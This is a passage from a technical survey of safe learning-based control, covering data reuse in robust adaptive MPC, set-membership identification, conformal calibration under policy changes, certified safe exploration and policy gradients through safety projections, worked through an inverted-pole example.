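Changing A or B shifts each residual by an amount that depends on the state and input, so Zanon and Gros conclude that the residual of every recorded transition must be recomputed. Changing only the offset avoids this because it shifts every residual equally. For example, adding 0.02 to every prediction lowers every residual by 0.02, so the hull of the residuals moves without changing shape and the same transitions still define its vertices.

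Without the states, the controller has to allow for the largest possible change. In this example, that widens the old interval to [−0.12, 0.13] and shrinks the safe set from 0.76 to 0.68.

### Keeping enough to recompute

The simplest remedy is to store every full transition and recompute all the residuals after each update. At eight bytes per number, the drone would fill about 1.9 gigabytes a day, which is easy to store. The computation is harder, because when RL chooses the model, each candidate has to satisfy a constraint for every record. Schoellig and colleagues concentrate on offline learning, where this is more manageable because collecting data and learning are typically separate from operating the controller.

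A smaller set of full transitions can also be enough. Write each record as one long vector ξ = (x, u, x⁺). Under any linear model, its residual is

w = x⁺ − Ax − Bu − b.

If one record's vector ξ is a weighted average of other records' vectors, its residual is the same weighted average of their residuals for any model parameters A, B and b, so it always lies within their convex hull. For example, each of record D's three numbers is halfway between those of records A and B, so its residual is halfway between theirs under both the old model (0.07) and the new one (0.075). The controller can discard record D permanently, but it has to keep record B.

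Keeping the vertices of the convex hull of the full transitions is therefore sufficient for every linear model and every convex uncertainty set. If learning may choose any linear model, these vertices are also the smallest sufficient collection, because each one has an extreme residual under some model.

The drawback is that the drone's hull now has 28 dimensions instead of 12. A box has 4,096 corners in 12 dimensions and about 268 million in 28. With so many directions in which a record can lie outside the rest, few records lie between the others, so taking the hull may discard very few of them.

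### Separate models for safety and performance

Recomputing is unnecessary if the model behind the constraints never changes, as in the two-model controller from 2011 described earlier. Zanon and Gros propose a similar division as future work, with a fixed model for safety and one or more adaptive models, possibly nonlinear, for predicting the cost. The safety model's residuals remain valid, so the compressed hull does too.

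The drawback of a fixed safety model is that its errors always count as disturbances. Suppose a pole's true growth factor is 1.15 and its wind never exceeds 0.08, but the safety model uses a factor of 1.2. The residual is −0.05x + w, which can reach 0.13 in either direction, and the safe set ends at 0.85. With the correct factor and wind bound, the controller could use the whole range. The −0.05x error pulls the pole towards upright, but a single uncertainty set for all states allows for it pushing in either direction. Making the performance model more accurate cannot recover the lost range.

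Sanchez, Fele and Limon (2025), in *An adaptive extension to robust data-driven predictive control under parametric uncertainty*, separate the data instead of the models. They design the feedback directly from records of a linear system whose parameters vary within known bounds. An offline data set covers the extreme parameter values, and a rolling window holds the latest measurements. The feedback must reduce the cost for every system compatible with the offline data, while the window gives a tighter estimate of the cost for the current system. The controller can safely drop measurements from the window because the robust guarantee depends instead on the offline experiments having covered the extremes.

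### Storing the parameters that remain possible

Set-membership identification stores neither transitions nor residuals, only the range of parameter values that the records leave possible. For the pole, each record requires the growth factor a to satisfy

|x⁺ − u − ax| ≤ w̄.

With w̄ = 0.1, record A requires |1.04 − 0.8a| ≤ 0.1, so the growth factor a lies between 1.175 and 1.425. Record B requires |a − 1.14| ≤ 0.1, so a lies between 1.04 and 1.24. Together they put a between 1.175 and 1.24. Records C and D don't narrow this range further, because a hardly affects the next state when the tilt is near zero.

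The controller can now delete all four records and keep two numbers. Robust adaptive MPC plans against the wind and every factor in the interval, which gives a safe set of 0.2/0.24 = 0.83. The nominal factor used to predict the cost can change without affecting the constraints. Record B rules out the factor of 1.25 that caused trouble earlier, because that factor would require a disturbance of 0.11.

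*Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) points out that with several unknown parameters, the exact set gains new faces as records arrive and can become arbitrarily complex. Many methods therefore use an enclosing shape with a fixed number of faces. In *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020), the controller uses the last s measurements in small linear programs that move each face inward as far as the data allow. The shape always encloses the exact set, so the true parameter stays inside.

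Simple shapes can still waste much of the information in the data. Suppose the strength of the pole's motor is also unknown, so that x⁺ = ax + bu + w, with a between 1.1 and 1.3 and b between 0.8 and 1.2. The smallest box containing every pair (a, b) consistent with records A and B still includes a = 1.3 and b = 0.8, although record B rules this pair out because it would require a disturbance of 0.22. With the exact set, the controller could certify tilts up to 0.78, but with the box it can certify only 0.47. A shape with more faces would recover some of the difference but make the optimisation larger. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) uses a hypercube, which it recomputes from the previous hypercube and the last M records.

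*Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* proves that sets with a fixed number of faces shrink to the true parameter with probability 1, as long as the inputs vary enough and the disturbance bound is tight, meaning that real disturbances come arbitrarily close to it. If the wind never exceeds 0.08 but the designer assumes 0.1, the interval for the pole's growth factor can never become narrower than 0.04. *Robust adaptive model predictive control with persistent excitation conditions* (2022) gives a version of the result for updates that use a window of recent records. The window must be at least as long as the period over which the inputs are sufficiently varied.

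A bound that is too small does more harm. If the true factor is 1.2 and a gust of 0.15 occurs at a tilt of 0.8, the record confines the factor to between 1.26 and 1.51. This excludes the true value, and no later record can restore it. In a residual hull, the same gust would only have enlarged the uncertainty set. Set-membership identification therefore solves the problem of changing models by relying more heavily on w̄, which finite data cannot confirm.

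### When the system drifts

Real systems also change as bearings wear, batteries age and vehicles carry different loads, so recorded data may no longer describe the current system. Old data then support a guarantee only if the designer can bound how fast the system changes.

*Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems* (Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski, 2017) assumes a limit on how much the model can change per step, and loosens the condition each record sets as the record ages. Suppose the pole's growth factor can change by up to 0.001 per step. After 100 steps it may have changed by up to 0.1, so for a record at x = 0.8 the possible error in the next state grows by 0.08. Record A's condition loosens from |1.04 − 0.8a| ≤ 0.1 to |1.04 − 0.8a| ≤ 0.18. If record B is equally old, the two records together now limit the factor only to the range from 1.075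 to 1.34.

This also shows when a record becomes useless. If the designer knows from physics that the factor always lies between 1.1 and 1.3, record B stops narrowing that range after 60 steps and record A after 75. Tanaskovic and colleagues therefore keep only a fixed number of recent constraints. Keeping more makes the controller less conservative but takes more memory and computation. Their method covers systems that are stable without control, so the pole would first need to be stabilised by a known feedback law.

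Discarding old records has opposite effects in set-membership identification and in a residual hull. In set-membership identification, each record rules out parameter values, so dropping one can only enlarge the set of values that remain. The guarantee still holds, but the controller becomes more conservative. A residual hull contains the disturbances the controller must guard against, and dropping a record can shrink it. For example, deleting last winter's strongest gust because it is old would remove protection against gusts that strong, without any evidence that they have stopped.

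A plan also has to allow for drift during its own horizon. *Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC* (2025), which uses one spacecraft to free a stuck structure on another, widens the parameter set for each step into the future, a method called dilation. With the pole's interval of 1.175 to 1.24, a plan ten steps ahead would allow for factors from 1.165 to 1.25. Dilation also protects recursive feasibility. If the next interval is computed from the dilated one and the new measurement, it lies inside the range that the old plan already covered. A controller that instead rebuilds its interval from a short window may lose an old record that is still informative, and the interval can then widen beyond what the plan allowed for.

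Sudden changes break the assumed limit. The old and new records then come from different systems, and *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) notes that there may be no parameters consistent with both. Tanaskovic and colleagues suggest treating an empty parameter set as an alarm and restarting from the full range of physically possible values.

The alarm can come too late to preserve the safety guarantee. Suppose the pole's growth factor jumps from 1.2 to 1.3 while the controller's interval runs from 1.175 to 1.24. At a tilt of 0.8, the next record contradicts the interval only if the wind pushes outward with more than 0.052. After a weaker gust, the record still fits the interval, so the controller keeps using it even though it excludes the true factor. If the strongest gust comes at a tilt of 0.83, the alarm is immediate, but the pole is already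 at 0.88. The largest safe set for a factor of 1.3 ends at 0.67, so restarting the identification cannot restore the guarantee.

### When a new policy changes the data

Calibration data can become invalid when the policy changes, even if the model and the system stay the same. Conformal prediction requires exchangeable records, but a new policy takes the system to different states.

Suppose the pole's true growth factor is 1.25, the model uses 1.2, and the wind w is uniformly distributed within ±0.1. The residual is then 0.05x + w. While the old policy holds the pole at x = 0, 90% of the residuals lie within ±0.09. If a new policy holds it at x = 0.9, the residuals range from −0.055 to 0.145, and only 72.5% lie within ±0.09. Recomputing the old residuals would not help, because they were already correct.

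The problem is worse when other agents react to the controller. For example, engineers record how pedestrians move around a car and use the prediction errors to set a safety margin. The margin changes how the car drives, and the pedestrians respond to the new driving, so the margin no longer matches their behaviour. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift and looks for a margin that remains correct after pedestrians respond to the driving it produces.

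In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) seek a guarantee for every policy update. In each episode they run the current policy many times, record the largest prediction error in each run, and take a high quantile q of these errors. They then add to q a bound, M, on how much the next policy could increase the error in any run.

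If the new policy's error is never more than M above the old policy's under the same random events, and the old error stays below q in 90% of runs, then the new error stays below q + M in at least 90% of runs. For the pole, moving from 0 to 0.9 changes the residual by 0.045, so the bound rises from 0.09 to 0.135. The new bound covers 95% of the new residuals, more than the required 90%.

Finding M is circular, because M depends on the new policy, and the new policy depends on the safety radius r, which includes M. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues resolve this with a constant κ, which bounds how much a change in the radius can alter the prediction error through the policy. If κ is below 1 and the measured quantile is smaller than the current radius, the next radius is

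r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ).

In a simulation of one drone flying among five others, the radius started at 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and the first quantile was about 1.31 metres. The formula gives a second radius of 3.82 metres, and by the sixth episode the radius was close to 1 metre. The controller thus becomes less cautious in steps small enough for the old data to cover.

The other simulation had a car and a pedestrian. When the controller recalibrated after each episode but left out the extra margin M, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within the predicted region fell to almost zero in the early episodes. The share also collapsed when the controller kept using its first calibration. With the margin, it stayed at the 90% target. In the drone simulation, every method avoided all collisions, with or without M. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones,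 which had learned to avoid collisions themselves and so reacted little to the changes in policy.

The guarantee allows a 10% failure rate, and each calibration has up to a 5% chance of missing that target. Over 20 episodes, the guaranteed probability that every calibration is valid falls to 0.95^20, or about 36%. The bound M requires Lipschitz constants for the pedestrian's reactions, which are at least as hard to certify as those of a machine. The proof that the radius converges needs κ below 1/3, so it doesn't cover the drone simulation, although the radius did settle there.

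*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends the same kind of offset to barrier-function controllers, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends it to groups of agents that update their safety margins together.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the old data by reweighting them. Its policies choose actions at random with known probabilities. If the new policy chooses an action five times as often as the old one did, each old record of that action counts five times in the estimate of the new policy's risk. The estimate is poor when it depends on a few records with large weights, so the method caps the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. With a cap of 2, the new policy can choose an action at most 20% of the time if the safe policy chose it 10% of the time.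 The calibration data determine how high the cap can be for a given risk tolerance.

Prinster and colleagues also identify a problem with any reuse of recorded data. A designer who estimates the risk of many candidate policies and picks the least conservative one that looks safe will tend to pick one whose estimated risk is too low by chance. Their procedure corrects for this selection effect and needs no Lipschitz constants.

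Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. It is less suited to a controller such as the pole's. It limits the average loss, so it cannot enforce a hard constraint, and it assumes that the environment responds to a given action as before. A deterministic controller gives no usable ratio for an input that the old policy never applied. Each input also affects the next state, so the ratios multiply along a run. A ratio of 1.1 per step becomes about 13,800 after 100 steps.

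Huriot and colleagues' adaptive margin avoids transferring a guarantee between policies, but it bounds only the average failure rate and needs a list of past errors that grows throughout the run.

### Nonlinear models and limited memory

The hull of full transitions depends on the model being linear. If learning adds 0.1x² to the pole's model and leaves the growth factor at 1.2, the residuals of records A and B become 0.016 and −0.04, while D's becomes 0.069, the largest of the four. No linear model could make D's residual the largest.

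The hull can be made to work again if the designer knows in advance which nonlinear functions the model may use. For example, storing x² as an extra coordinate makes the residual linear in the stored numbers, so the earlier argument applies for any coefficient of x². Set-membership identification can handle such models in the same way. In a neural network, however, training changes the functions themselves. If the network is flexible enough, it can fit every stored record exactly and still have an arbitrarily large error on a discarded one. No compression is lossless for such a model unless something limits how far the model can change.

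If the change to the model is limited, the designer can discard some of the records. The designer divides the states and inputs into small cells and keeps, in each cell, only the full transitions with the largest and smallest residuals under the original model. If the difference between the new and original models changes by at most L per unit of distance, and no two points in a cell are more than d apart, then a discarded residual lies at most Ld outside the range of the recomputed residuals kept in its cell. Adding a margin of Ld to that range therefore covers it. Unlike the Lipschitz constant of the real system, L depends only on two known models, so the designer can bound it without further data.

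For the pole with a growth factor of 1.25, L is 0.05. The change does not depend on the input, so 20 cells of width 0.1 are enough. They hold at most 40 records, and the margin is only 0.005. With 20 divisions for each of the drone's twelve states and four inputs, there would be about 7 × 10^20 cells. The controller needs to store only the cells it has visited, but with so many cells, almost every record could fall in a new one. Wider cells save memory but increase the margin, and a larger margin can leave the controller with no feasible plan.

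No method described here can keep a full hard safety guarantee for a system of that size while using bounded memory and a changing nonlinear model. A fixed safety model is probably the most practical choice for now, if its errors are small enough that the resulting uncertainty set leaves the controller enough safe actions to do its task.

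## Exploring with a safety certificate

Old records only describe states and inputs that the controller has already tried. To certify a wider range, it has to try new ones without violating the hard constraint. A safe-input certificate guarantees that every input applied during exploration keeps the system within its limits. A completeness certificate guarantees that exploration, once finished, has found everything the system can reach safely, up to a stated tolerance. A controller that applies one fixed safe law to the pole forever meets the first guarantee but never the second.

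### Random inputs within the safe range

Robust MPC provides the safe-input certificate with almost no extra work, because its proof of recursive feasibility doesn't involve the objective. The designer adds a term d·v_0 to the objective, where v_0 is the first planned input and d is a new random number at each step. The optimal input then tends to vary between steps, but it is always one that begins a safe plan.

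Suppose w̄ = 0.1, the pole is at 0.9 and the horizon is long enough to use nearly the whole safe set. The next tilt must stay within 1 under the worst wind, so 1.08 + u + 0.1 ≤ 1, and the permitted inputs run from −0.3 to −0.18. If the cost is u² + du, with d uniform between −0.6 and 0.6, the unconstrained optimum −d/2 would be spread evenly over the motor's range. With the constraints, 80% of the draws give exactly −0.18. At x = 1, every draw gives −0.3. (This one-sided exploration can also bias the gradients used to train a policy.)

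In the model x⁺ = ax + bu + w, large tilts x are the most informative about the pole's growth factor a, but they also leave the least room for exploration. If the motor's strength b is known, a single record confines a to an interval of ±w̄/|x|. The strength b is easier to learn at small tilts, where the inputs can vary more widely. Two records at the same tilt, with the most different inputs permitted there, confine b to ±2w̄ divided by the difference between the inputs.

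| Tilt | Permitted inputs | Growth factor, from one record | Motor strength, from two records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.3 | ±1 | ±0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.3 | ±0.2 | ±0.33 |
| 0.9 | −0.3 to −0.18 | ±0.11 | ±1.67 |
| 1 | −0.3 only | ±0.1 | no information |

Random inputs may not take the pole to the useful states. If the controller applies u = −0.7x plus a random input of at most 0.05, every input is safe, but the tilt never exceeds 0.3 once it has settled. That is far from the limit, and a record there narrows the growth factor to ±0.33 at best.

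### Safe for every model, or for at least one

A completeness certificate requires the controller to distinguish states it can certify as safe now from states that might turn out to be safe. Suppose the designer knows only that the pole's growth factor lies between 1.1 and 1.3, while the true value is 1.2. The pessimistic safe set contains the states that are safe for every factor in the interval, here tilts up to 0.2/0.3 = 0.67. The optimistic safe set contains the states that are safe for at least one factor in the interval, here all tilts up to 1. The true safe set lies between the two if the interval contains the true factor.

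The controller acts only within the pessimistic set and uses the optimistic set to decide where exploring could be useful. Suppose it moves the pole to a tilt of 0.6 and applies −0.3, and a gust of 0.06 pushes the pole inward. The next tilt is 0.36, which rules out growth factors above 1.267, so the pessimistic set expands to 0.75. A similar observation at 0.75 expands it to 0.79.

If inward gusts never exceed 0.06, this expansion stops at 0.8, because the controller must always allow for the possibility that a gust of 0.1 hid a larger growth factor. A stronger inward gust would let the expansion continue. The noise therefore limits what this kind of exploration can certify, and the general theory has a similar limit.

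### Maximum safe exploration

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear systems and whole policies. Its model set contains all dynamics that fit within a Gaussian-process band. A policy is pessimistically safe if, for every model in the set and every permitted disturbance, it keeps the system within its limits over the planning horizon and leaves it in a known safe set at the end. It is optimistically safe if it does this, with a margin ε, for at least one model.

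Each round of exploration has four steps.

1. Search for a pessimistically safe policy that, under at least one model, visits a state and input where the width of the band is at least ε_d.
2. Apply that policy for the whole horizon and record every transition. The system ends in the safe set whichever model is true.
3. Update the band and, where possible, enlarge the safe set.
4. Repeat until no such policy exists.

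Because the dynamics are unknown, the real system may never reach the state that the optimistic model predicted, but the attempt provides useful data either way. If the real trajectory stays close to the prediction, the system passes near the uncertain state and the controller collects data there. If the two trajectories separate by more than noise and small model errors could explain, the model must have been uncertain somewhere along the way, and the controller has collected data at that point.

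To make this precise, Prajapat and colleagues use a smaller tolerance ε_c for the data that the system actually collects, and set

ε_d = ε_c + L_w(ε_c + η̄)[1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1)].

Here η̄ bounds the noise, H is the number of steps in the plan, L limits how quickly two trajectories can separate, and L_w limits how quickly the width of the band can change between neighbouring states. With this choice, every plan yields at least one measurement where the width was ε_c or more.

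For the pole with feedback u = −0.7x, L is 0.5. With L_w = 0.1, ten steps, wind of 0.1 and ε_c = 0.01, the planning tolerance ε_d is about 0.037. Because of the wind, reducing ε_c can't bring ε_d below 0.025. Without feedback, L is 1.2 and ε_d rises to 0.48, which exceeds the motor's maximum push, so exploration would end before it learned anything useful.

### Why the exploration must end

The finite-time proof counts information. A measurement taken where the band is wide reduces the uncertainty by at least a fixed amount, apart from a factor β_n that widens the band slowly as data accumulate. The total information that n rounds could provide is at most γ_n, which for the usual kernels grows more slowly than n. The controller can't keep making informative measurements forever, because their combined information would eventually exceed this total. The number of rounds is therefore at most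 the largest n that satisfies

n/(β_nγ_n) ≤ C/ε_c²,

where C depends on the horizon and the noise.

When exploration ends, the controller can certify every policy that is truly safe with margin ε and connected to the policies it started from, possibly after a short manoeuvre inside the safe set. Both the certificate and safety throughout the run hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Two policies are connected if one can change gradually into the other without becoming unsafe. For example, suppose a robot can stop before a ditch or clear it by jumping at full speed, but would land in the ditch if it jumped at any intermediate speed. If the robot explores safely, it will never discover the full-speed jump.

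The theorem requires a known kernel with a valid bound on the function norm of the dynamics, known Lipschitz constants, and bounded noise with zero mean. It also requires a known safe set with a backup controller that works for every model in the band. For each of those models, the controller must be able to steer the system between any two states in the safe set within a fixed time.

The theorem proves that exploration ends, but its bound on the number of rounds can be too loose to use for scheduling. In the easiest case, the only unknown is a constant push on the pole of at most 0.1, on top of wind of up to 0.1. With ten-step plans, δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is about 980,000 rounds, or 9.8 million steps, which would take about 27 hours at 100 steps per second. A direct calculation shows that the band becomes narrow enough after about 11,300 records, which take about two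 minutes to collect at the same rate.

### Learning only what the task needs

Exploring the whole safe range is wasteful if the task uses only part of it. Prajapat and colleagues therefore offer a second algorithm, SageDynX, which compares two estimates of the achievable reward. The optimistic problem gives an upper estimate of what any safe policy might achieve, and the pessimistic problem gives a lower bound on what a certified policy will achieve. When the two are close enough, the controller stops exploring, even if its model is still poor in regions that don't matter for the task.

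SageDynX also replans as soon as it has an informative measurement. Each plan must still allow a return to the safe set, but the system usually doesn't have to complete the return. In exchange, the near-optimality proof assumes that the dynamics inside the safe set are already known to within ε_c.

SageDynX was tested on a simulated racing car with four state variables and a simulated drone with six, using ten random seeds for each. It was compared with a controller that didn't learn and one that explored first (for 500 steps on the drone and 1,000 on the car) before pursuing the task. SageDynX had about ten times less regret, measured against a controller that knew the true dynamics. Computing a control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds on average. These results are good evidence that task-directed exploration saves time, but the simulations don't show whether the assumed norm bound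 would be valid on a real car.

### ActSafe and the weaker guarantee

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses the same combination of optimism and pessimism for episodic reinforcement learning. In the first phase, the algorithm chooses from the policies it classifies as safe the one that visits the most uncertain states. In the second phase, it maximises the reward. The paper's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy used during learning is safe, and that after finitely many episodes the final policy is within ε of the best one in a safe set reachable from the initial policies.

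"Safe" here means that the expected total cost of an episode stays within a budget, so it is the weakest of the three requirements described at the start. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, a known norm bound and at least one initial policy that stays within the budget.

In theory, the algorithm certifies a new policy if it is close enough to one already known to be safe, but this rule permits only tiny steps. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each violation counts as 1 against the safety budget, and the known policy leaves 1 unit of that budget unused. Even if the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the new policy's inputs can differ from the known policy's by at most 0.01% of the noise's standard deviation. The required number of episodes also contains a factor of T⁶, where T is the episode length, so doubling T multiplies that factor by 64.

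The practical version of ActSafe drops the closeness rule and accepts any policy whose expected cost stays within the budget under all plausible models. As and colleagues ran it with a Gaussian-process model for ten episodes on a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole, and it incurred no safety cost while learning. A version that planned with the average model incurred costs, as did an exploration algorithm without safety constraints, though both reached higher rewards.

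For tasks controlled from camera images, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. Because a network with random weights cannot predict what is safe, each run began with 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the data, during which the algorithm could violate the constraints without penalty. Afterwards, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the other methods tested, and in one set of tasks with sparse rewards it exceeded the safety limit only once. But a robot that must not violate the constraints even at the start would need those 200,000 steps to come from a simulator or a supervised test site.

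### Exploring without a backup controller

All of these methods start from something known to be safe. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) claim that their method needs neither a prior model nor a backup controller. It uses a barrier function h and a Gaussian process that predicts how fast h will change under each input.

If any inputs satisfy the barrier condition even under the worst plausible prediction, a filter applies the one closest to the input chosen for the task. Otherwise the controller explores by applying the input with the best plausible prediction. If that input works, the system moves away from danger. If it doesn't, the measurement shows that the prediction was too optimistic, and the controller tries again with a better model. The approach borrows from bandit algorithms, which search for the best of several options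 by trying the one that could plausibly be best.

The proof is a race between learning and motion. The state can only move at a limited speed, so it needs a minimum time to reach the edge of the safe set. The information-gain argument limits how many measurements the controller can make before the filter works everywhere in the safe set. If the controller samples quickly enough, it finishes learning first. (The published theorem prints the condition on the sampling time the wrong way round, asking for a long interval, but its proof requires a short one.)

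In the pole example, suppose the designer knows everything except which way the motor is wired, and w̄ = 0.1. At a tilt of 0.5, the controller tries −0.3. If the motor is wired backwards, the worst next tilt is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. This reveals the mistake, and a full push the other way then keeps the pole within its limit. At a tilt of 0.7, the controller would need a push greater than 0.1 to be sure of detecting the motor's direction despite the wind, and a wrong guess could take the tilt past 1.04. Without a backup, the controller can therefore learn safely only while it can still recover from a wrong guess.

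The conference abstract that Capone and colleagues published makes the method sound more general than the theorem. It says that the method needs no prior model or backup controller, provided that the true system lies in a known type of function space. But the theorem also requires the following:

- a known barrier function that is valid for the true system with some margin, so that a sufficiently good input exists at every state;
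- a known bound on the function norm of the dynamics;
- a known limit on how fast the state can change;
- a start well inside the safe set.

The barrier function largely replaces a backup controller, although a valid barrier function only guarantees that a safe input exists, while a backup controller specifies one. Knowing that a barrier function is valid still requires information about the dynamics. For example, 1 − |x| is a valid barrier function for the pole with a growth factor of 1.2 and wind of 0.1, but not with a factor of 1.25. A designer without a model could not tell these cases apart. For many machines, a hand-tuned backup controller is probably easier to obtain than a barrier function for dynamics that nobody has identified.

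The sampling requirement can also be severe. For example, a system might have one state variable and a constant drift as its only unknown. If the norm bound and all the Lipschitz and speed constants are 1, the measurement noise and barrier margin are both 0.1, and δ = 0.01, the theorem allows up to about 11,000 measurements and requires a sampling interval below 5 microseconds. The simulations used intervals of 10 microseconds, or 100,000 measurements per second, and each measurement had to include the state's rate of change.

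In simulation, the filter became usable after about six seconds on a car with cruise control and about two seconds on a quadrotor, and neither system left its safe set. The quadrotor's motors were far stronger than a real drone's, with thrust that could produce an acceleration of up to 15,000 m/s², compared with 9.81 m/s² for gravity. Across 100 starting points for each system, Capone and colleagues found that failures became more common as sampling slowed, although their method failed less often than random exploration.

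### Do controllers need to fail to learn what is unsafe?

The methods above predict failures from safe data by assuming that the dynamics are smooth enough. Without a model, a controller may have to find the limit of safe operation by crossing it. In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) present a way to learn from samples which states and inputs are safe. They state that safety is guaranteed only after the measure has been learned, although using the estimate before then reduces failures considerably.

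*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) shows that a controller doesn't need to learn all of the unsafe inputs if it always applies the permitted input closest to what a nominal policy proposes. The learned constraint gives the right policy exactly when it permits the safe input nearest the proposal and excludes every unsafe input that is at least as close. The paper calls these unsafe inputs the critical set.

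When the pole is at 0.9 and there is no wind, inputs above −0.08 eventually lead to failure. If the nominal policy proposes 0, the nearest safe input is −0.08, so the critical set runs from just above −0.08 to 0.08. The learned constraint could wrongly permit an input of 0.2 without harm, because the controller would choose −0.08, which is closer to 0. But if the nominal policy changes, the critical set also changes, and a previously harmless error can become dangerous.

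They tested this on a simulated hovercraft with one state variable and one input. Over 20 episodes and 196 samples, the controller learned a policy whose inputs differed from the ideal ones by an average of 2% of the input range, even though its estimate of the safe set was 43% too small. It failed four times, the last in episode 15.

Four failures are acceptable in a simulator but not on a machine with a hard constraint. The theorem identifies which errors a constraint must avoid, but it doesn't imply that failures are necessary. A model-based controller can exclude the critical set without visiting it, because records of the pole at 0.5 narrow the range of possible growth factors and help predict what would happen at 0.99. This prediction assumes that the same dynamics apply at both tilts. If the pole had a loose joint that slipped only beyond 0.95, the safe records would not show it, and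 the controller would need prior knowledge or a failure to detect it.

### Stochastic systems and processes that can't restart

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, consider systems in which the size of the random disturbance is unknown and may depend on the state. For example, air may be more turbulent near a building. Their method learns the probability distribution of the state over time under each control law in a given family. It starts from at least one law known to be safe and at least one known to bring the system to a state where it can be reset.

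For each law it tries, the method runs the system several times from the same starting distribution and estimates the probabilities that the system will be in the safe region at a given moment and that a reset will be possible. A kernel method extends these estimates to untried laws, with error bounds. The method next runs the most uncertain experiment whose lower bounds on both probabilities are high enough, and it stops exploring when the remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold.

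A strict safety requirement calls for many repeated runs. If a control law is safe 99% of the time, it takes about 400 runs to estimate that figure by simple counting with a standard error of half a percentage point. The guarantee applies to each moment separately, so it is weaker than one for a whole run. Brogat-Motte and colleagues report that the method performed well on safety, accuracy and computing time in a simulated two-dimensional system, which is far simpler than most industrial processes.

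Resets are particularly difficult in process control. They point out that a batch chemical reactor can often be reset only in its early phases, before irreversible reactions occur. For such a reactor, their method could certify only short experiments, and the later phases would remain unexplored even if they were safe.

### Checking the certificate, scaling it up and exploring in a single run

A completeness certificate is only as reliable as the norm bound and kernel behind it, and the data may not reveal errors in either. In the Gaussian-process formulas, once the settings are fixed, the width of the band depends on where the controller took its measurements but not on the measured values, so a poor fit doesn't widen the band. The exploration can therefore end on schedule with a band that excludes the true dynamics. If successive bands conflicted so much that no model fit all of them, that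 would reveal the error, but a narrow spike in the dynamics between measurements wouldn't cause such a conflict.

Overestimating the norm is safe but slows exploration. Brogat-Motte and colleagues suggest that future methods could adapt the bound online by doubling it. However, a controller that doubles its bound only after the data contradict it may already have applied an unsafe input.

High dimension is a problem for any algorithm, however cleverly it chooses its experiments. Prajapat and colleagues prove lower bounds on the number of samples needed to guarantee near-optimal performance. For the Matérn kernel, a common choice for rougher functions, the bound grows in proportion to

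(1/ε²)(1/ε)^(n/ν),

where n is the number of state variables and ν is the assumed smoothness. With ν = 2.5, halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by about 5 for one state variable and about 111 for twelve. Much smoother functions need far fewer samples, but the designer would then have to justify assuming that much smoothness. A known physical structure could help more, because the controller would have to learn only a few parameters instead of a whole function.

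In theory, a controller can now explore in one uninterrupted run, because the method of Prajapat and colleagues doesn't need resets. But each exploratory plan must allow a return to the safe set, which rules out irreversible steps such as those in the reactor. The proof also assumes that the dynamics never change. If the machine wears, old records become less informative, so the controller might have to keep exploring for as long as the machine runs. The completeness guarantees above don't cover that case.

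## Training a policy whose actions the safety layer changes

Many designers let an ordinary RL algorithm propose any input and put a safety layer, such as a predictive filter, between the algorithm and the machine. The machine stays safe, but when the layer changes an input, the algorithm receives the result of an input it didn't propose. Suppose w̄ = 0.1 and the pole is at 0.9, where the permitted inputs run from −0.3 to −0.18. If the policy proposes −0.05, the layer applies −0.18, and the next tilt and cost result from −0.18. An algorithm that ignores the difference can adjust the policy in the wrong direction.

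### Passing the gradient through the projection

Policy gradient methods change a policy's parameters θ in small steps that lower the expected total cost J. For a deterministic policy π_θ, the gradient is

∇J = E[∇_θπ_θ(x) ∇_uA(x, u)].

The advantage A is the extra total cost of applying u now and following the policy afterwards. A second learned function, the critic, estimates it. The first factor measures how the input changes with the parameters, and the second measures how the cost changes with the input.

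With a safety layer, the first factor must describe the executed input. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derive the correction for a layer that applies the permitted input nearest to the proposal. Suppose the proposal violates one constraint s(u) ≤ 0. The executed input u then satisfies

u − π_θ + μ∇s(u) = 0 and s(u) = 0,

where the multiplier μ measures how hard the constraint pushes back. If the proposal changes by a small dπ, the executed input changes by du, with

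H du + ∇s dμ = dπ and ∇sᵀdu = 0,

where H = I + μ∇²s accounts for the curvature of the limit. The second equation means that u can only slide along the limit. So du = Nn, where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors along the limit. Multiplying the first equation by Nᵀ removes the ∇s term and leaves NᵀHNn = Nᵀdπ. Therefore

du = M dπ, with M = N(NᵀHN)⁻¹Nᵀ,

and the correct gradient is E[∇_θπ_θ M ∇_uA]. The same formula covers several active constraints if their gradients are linearly independent.

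For the pole, M is 1 when the layer leaves the proposal unchanged and 0 when the layer alters it. With two inputs and a straight limit, M keeps the part of a change in the proposal that runs along the limit and removes the part that points across it. A curved limit also shrinks the part that remains. If the permitted inputs form a disc and the proposal is twice as far from the centre as the edge, a small sideways change in the proposal moves the executed input half as far.

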